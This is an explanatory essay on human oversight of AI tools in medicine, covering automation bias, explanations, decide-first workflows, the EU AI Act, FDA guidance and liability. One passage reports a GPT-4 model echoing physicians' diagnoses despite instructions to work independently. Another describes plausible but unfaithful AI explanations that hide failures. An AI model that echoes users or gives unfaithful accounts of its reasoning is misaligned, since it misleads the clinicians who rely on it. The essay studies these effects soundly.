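The two experiments also gave people different ways to respond to doubt. Bahner's participants could open the readings that confirmed or contradicted a diagnosis. Someone who doubts an AI's view of a hotel review can only reread the review, and people are poor at judging such reviews. Showing the physician some of the wrist tool's mistakes is therefore more likely to help if she also learns how to check a suspected fracture. If she sees only the mistakes, she may distrust the tool on adults too.

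He and colleagues designed their exercise partly because an AI's measured accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar data. But they didn't include such data in the test, so their result covers only familiar reviews.

### Why lessons stop at the cases someone has found

All these methods need someone to find out where the tool is weak before the training begins. The algorithms need cases with known answers, and Cabrera's messages need an accuracy figure for each group. If a hospital has no children's X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, it can't calculate the tool's error rate on children or use a child's X-ray as a training example.

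The learning model in the 2022 paper also implies that a person returns to her old habit when a new case isn't similar to any of the lessons. A physician who has learned to doubt the tool on children, and on adults with metal plates, would still trust it on images from a new scanner. She might even trust it more. In Cabrera's review task, people who saw messages about groups of cases where the AI was weak did better on the other cases, apparently because they relied on the AI more when no message appeared. That was sensible in the experiment, where the AI was right on 95% of those other cases, but it would be a mistake on cases where the AI had a weakness nobody had found.

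General lessons about AI can be taught without a list of its weak spots, but the physicians who followed GPT-4o's planted errors had completed a 20-hour course of this kind. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared five much shorter introductions among 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's judgements of individual cases matched the AI's performance. People didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, and which set of 15 images they saw mattered much more than the introduction.

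The display in that experiment also showed a reliability score, based on how similarly the model processed the image and its training images. For some images, the model gave a confident answer but the reliability score was low. But all the images came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment is at best a mild test of unfamiliar cases.

A description of the training data, such as "the developers used only adult wrists", may be a more useful general lesson. It requires no error rate or list of failures, and it might also lead the physician to ask which scanners and injuries the data included. But it can't help with differences she doesn't notice in the patient or the image.

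### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might reveal an error that no trainer had anticipated. If a tool's stated reasons don't fit the patient, the physician could reject its answer without knowing what was in the training data, as long as she is able to judge those reasons.

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, tested explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Participants saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation. The explanation could be a set of similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, or a paragraph from a language model.

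According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that those who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it.

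If these figures are percentage points, the explanations help lay people overall only when the AI is right on more than about 61% of cases:

0.134p > 0.211(1 − p), so p > 0.61

The average gain would be about 12 points with an AI that was 96% accurate, like the wrist tool on adults, but an AI that was 60% accurate, like the tool on children, would produce an average loss of about 0.4 points. A developer who tested the explanations only on familiar cases would see only the gain.

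The physicians did better. Zewe reports that wrong advice didn't mislead them, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes the effect of the explanations as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The physicians' accuracy improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8%, compared with 17.7% when a language model explained it, though that difference could be due to chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations, which is an advantage if it helps them decide when to ask a specialist.

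These physicians seem to have resisted wrong advice much better than the ones who read GPT-4o's planted errors or the radiologists who rated mammograms. The study's lead author, Orson Xu, thinks that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's answer with it. The task may have helped too, because physicians who list several diagnoses can add the AI's suggestion without dropping their own. Lay people did a different task, so we can't be certain that expertise explains the contrast between them and the physicians.

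In the same study, people did much better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or irrelevant features, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. This gives some support to the idea of a human reserve. But an image that looks atypical to a doctor isn't necessarily unlike the training data, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether people relied on the AI less for these images.

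Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation that pointed to features of the lesion. The explanations increased their trust and confidence. When an overseer meets an unfamiliar case, this increase helps only if the AI is right.

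### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Many explanations fail because checking them takes nearly as much work as doing the task alone. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to verify, and when correct answers earned more money.

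This agrees with the checking rule used earlier. The physician who believed the tool erred on 2% of cases valued a check at 1.6 units and skipped it because it cost 2. If an explanation halved the cost to 1, she would check, and she would do so for the child's X-ray too, even without knowing it was unfamiliar.

However, the explanation may also change what she believes. If its fluent wording convinces her that this answer has only a 1% chance of being wrong, a check is worth 0.8 and she skips it again. The lay people in the skin study couldn't easily verify the language model's explanations, even though they were easy to read. A description of an irregular border is hard to assess for someone who doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be. A highlighted path through a maze is easier to verify, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall.

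The wrist tool might display a note beside its box that a dark line crosses the bone near its end. This would be an accurate description of the growth plate, but it would sound like evidence of a fracture. A more useful display would show the X-ray beside one of a normal wrist from a patient of the same age, so the physician could see the same line in both. But the developers would need to include children in the reference images, and if they had thought to do that, they might also have included children in the training data.

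An AI's account of itself can also be misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which people find coherent, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful and hide the failure it was supposed to expose. A faithful one could show, for example, that the tool had relied on a hospital's metal marker, but this would help only someone who knew that the marker was a bad reason.

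Liu, Lai and Tan compared cases inside and outside an AI's training distribution, and their interactive explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the unfamiliar cases. Neither the maze experiments nor the published accounts of the skin study make that comparison.

### Making people decide first

A hospital could avoid the problem of persuasion by delaying the AI's answer. *Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The software might make them commit to an answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

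Committing first is useful for unfamiliar cases because it doesn't require anyone to know where the AI fails. The emergency physician would look at the child's wrist and write down what she saw before the box appeared. If she recognised the growth plate, the box would then conflict with a judgement she had already made. In the skin study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis.

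Having people record an answer before they see the AI's advice is only a partial defence against over-trust, because they can still abandon that answer. The radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues did so in about a third of cases. Their first readings still left a record of what the advice had changed, which a hospital could use to find the tool's errors.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of review with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group first answered using the usual reference sources, then pasted their answers into the chat, read the AI's opinion and could revise. The AI was also supposed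 to produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82% after revising. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about 10 points. Physicians using reference sources alone averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

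The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI, so part of their improvement could come from looking at the case a second time. Both groups still did better than the physicians in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, where GPT-4 gave almost no benefit on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

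These results favour showing the AI's answer first, but the AI was better than most of the physicians on these cases. When advice is usually right, a workflow that leads people to follow it will usually score well. The researchers planted no errors and note that the model might perform differently on atypical cases. On a case where the AI did worse than the physician, the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion could score higher. Even in this trial, seeing the AI's opinion lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, about 8% of the total, and raised it in 52.

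The physicians' answers could also influence the AI. The researchers compared the physicians' first diagnoses with the AI's list in a sample of 58 cases. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's input, but when it saw her answers first, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it worked independently. A physician who reads such a list may think a second opinion has confirmed her own, when the AI has partly repeated it. If she is wrong and the case is unfamiliar to the model, its agreement could leave her with no reason to ask someone else.

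Software can prevent this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it to the physician only after she has committed to her own. The wrist tool already works from the image alone, so only the physician needs to be kept from seeing the other's answer too early.

Deciding first also takes time. Cases in the trial took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant.

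Even a short delay per X-ray adds up. Suppose reading first adds 20 seconds to each of 1,000 wrists, or about five and a half hours, and raises the share of the tool's 58 errors that the physician catches from 50% to 75%. She would catch about 14 more errors, five of them on children, and spend roughly 23 extra minutes for each one. This doesn't count any right answers from the tool that she would overrule.

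If the hospital required the physician to read first only on children's cases, it would catch the same five errors with about 17 minutes of extra work. It could make that rule because it knew that age mattered. The physician would have to read first on every case to catch errors on a kind of patient that nobody had identified.

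## What the law asks of human overseers

A hospital can decide for itself whether physicians read each X-ray before they see the tool's box. Lawmakers have begun to decide other matters, including what a developer must tell overseers and what powers overseers must have. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most explicit rules. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For the wrist tool, the provider is the developer and the deployer is the hospital.

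### The duties in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act applies to systems classed as high-risk, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and much of medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. These must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things.

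Under the Act, the physician must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect unexpected performance. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about mental models, but it doesn't specify how detailed her understanding has to be. A developer could argue that knowing the wrist tool's overall accuracy is enough, although that figure does not show how the tool performs on children. Detecting unexpected performance is even more demanding, because the box itself gives no sign of an error.

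She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness gives her a general reason for caution but doesn't help her identify which box to doubt, and errors planted in GPT-4o's output still misled physicians who had received AI training. An inspector would struggle to verify her awareness except by checking that she had attended a course or read a notice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias asymmetric, since the Act requires the provider to enable awareness of it. But the hospital controls much of what makes people over-rely on a tool, such as a full waiting room. Article 26 does require the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

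The remaining abilities are to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The physician can already ignore a box, so the power to override adds little for her. That power matters more for a system that acts by itself, or in a hospital where managers expect staff to follow the software. But its usefulness depends on how well she judges when to use it.

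The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for X-rays. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match far more easily than whether one person remained aware of a bias.

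The article says oversight must aim to reduce risks from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers some unfamiliar cases. If the developer intended the wrist tool only for adults, using it on a child is arguably misuse, but anyone could foresee it in an emergency department, so the developer would have to plan for it. The requirement helps much less when a case differs in a way nobody has thought of.

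### When the duties begin

None of these Article 14 duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

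Lawmakers came close to exempting medical devices from these rules. Industry groups wanted AI in devices to be covered only by the existing medical-device regulations, and the European Parliament had proposed a version of this, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The final agreement exempted machinery from most of the Act but kept medical devices in. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, said this was not the outcome it had sought. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may still fall outside the high-risk rules.

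The legal position could change before 2028. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection. In those cases, the Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14.

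Older systems are exempt for longer. If the developer puts the wrist tool on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Retraining the tool on children's X-rays might count as a significant change, in which case fixing the problem would subject the developer to requirements it could otherwise avoid.

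A weaker duty has applied since February 2025, requiring providers and deployers to attend to their staff's *AI literacy*. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level, but the Omnibus requires them only to take measures that support its development, and states that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level. A hospital could therefore comply by offering a sensible course, whether or not the physician learned where the tool fails.

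### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation from software helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates that software. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that law. It replaced a version dated 6 January, which, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, had replaced guidance from 2022.

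Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines, and it must support a clinician's decision with recommendations. Finally, it must enable her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The wrist tool fails the first criterion because it analyses X-rays, so it remains a device regardless of what information it gives the physician.

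The FDA interprets the last criterion in light of automation bias. It reasons that the bias grows when a decision is urgent because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the criterion, however clear its explanations are. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight.

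Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A more basic problem is that having time doesn't guarantee review. The physicians who saw errors planted in GPT-4o's output had more than 12 minutes per case, and the errors still lowered their scores. The criterion also concerns whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review its recommendations, and a clinician who can review a recommendation may not. The FDA partly allows for this by noting that some developers may need to test usability.

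### What users learn about the training data

The physician in the wrist example did not know that the developers had trained the tool on adults. Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires instructions for use that cover a system's intended purpose and accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance on specific groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. From August 2028, a provider of a new wrist tool would probably have to disclose that the data came from adults, although providers could dispute whether "where appropriate" covers less obvious gaps.

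The FDA's guidance is more detailed but only advisory. It recommends that developers describe the data in plain language, including details such as relevant subgroups, diseases, collection sites, sex and ethnicity, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients. It also recommends that developers report validation results and identify groups on which the software's performance is untested or highly variable. These recommendations are for software seeking the exemption, so they don't determine what the maker of an image-reading device must disclose, which the guidance leaves to other rules.

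A disclosure can also reach the wrong person at the wrong time. A purchasing manager may read "adult wrists only" in a manual two years before the nine-year-old arrives. The FDA suggests putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the clinician, and having the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The wrist tool could display a note beside the box that the patient is younger than anyone in the training data. This would work like the warnings that helped people in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments, and would need only the patient's date of birth.

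### Liability and the cost of disagreeing

If a patient sues, a US jury may have to decide whether the physician met her duty of care, and a record that she overruled an AI could count against her. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 282 mock jurors in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a case in which an AI correctly flags a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

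Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The rest read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same conclusion both times. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) in the single-reading group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading group. Given the size of the groups, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

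The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. Their preference is consistent with the argument that physicians should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein described a trade-off between the extra reading time and the lower liability. However, a hospital could adopt the second reading as a legal precaution and let radiologists do it cursorily, which would protect them from liability but do less to protect patients.

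An earlier experiment by the same team found that jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had caught it. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that jurors were more lenient if they learned the AI's error rate. In one version, half of the AI's positive findings were false, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* An error rate can show a jury that disagreeing with the AI was reasonable, but if the AI is unusually inaccurate for a particular patient, its average error rate would understate how reasonable the disagreement was.

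Fear of such blame could push a physician towards the AI's answer even when she has good reason to reject it. Suppose the tool draws a box around a suspected fracture in a child's wrist, she sees no fracture, and there is a 27% chance that the wrist is broken. A missed fracture does the child 2 units of harm and a needless cast does 1.

expected harm if she overrules the box: 0.27 × 2 = 0.54

expected harm if she follows it: 0.73 × 1 = 0.73

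The child is better off if she overrules the box. But overruling a correct box might also bring her legal trouble, counted as 1 more unit of loss, while nobody would sue over a cast that the tool had recommended. In that case, her expected loss from overruling would rise to 0.27 × (2 + 1) = 0.81, and following the box would be safer for her. If reading first cut the legal loss to 0.5, her expected loss from overruling would be about 0.68, and her interest would match the child's again.

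Real verdicts may differ, because the mock jurors read a short description and answered yes or no, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The AI was right in the *Nature Health* experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a physician who followed a wrong box on a kind of patient the tool was never trained on.

### Whether mandated oversight can work

Supporters of these rules can argue that without them human oversight would often be nominal. A developer could sell a tool without saying whose data it was trained on, a manager could forbid staff to overrule it, and the physician would still take the blame for a wrong cast. Article 14 places the first duty on the developer, who knows most about the system, and that duty applies before anyone uses it. The physician can't tell what was in the training data from the boxes on her screen, so a rule that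 makes someone tell her fills a gap.

Ben Green argued the opposite in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Worse, he argued, the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility when those algorithms cause harm. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

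Green wrote about government, where an official may have no independent way to judge an output such as a risk score. A physician who can read a child's wrist X-ray is better able to judge a tool's output. But a duty to catch errors doesn't change how often she thinks the tool is wrong or how long a check takes, so she may still see little reason to check.

The best defense of the law is that Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee *effectively*, and effectiveness can be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the wrist tool, a checklist would confirm that the manual describes the training data, that staff have taken a course and that they can dismiss a box. An experiment would measure how many of the tool's errors physicians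 catch with these measures in place, and how many of its correct answers they overrule.

This reply concedes much of Green's point, because a checklist could approve exactly the arrangements he criticises. He proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit their case to public review. The two sides are therefore close, and disagree mainly about whether regulators will demand the experiment or settle for the checklist. Regulators would also have to check which cases the experiment included. If every X-ray came from an adult, the wrist tool could pass even if its overseers accepted all its errors on children.
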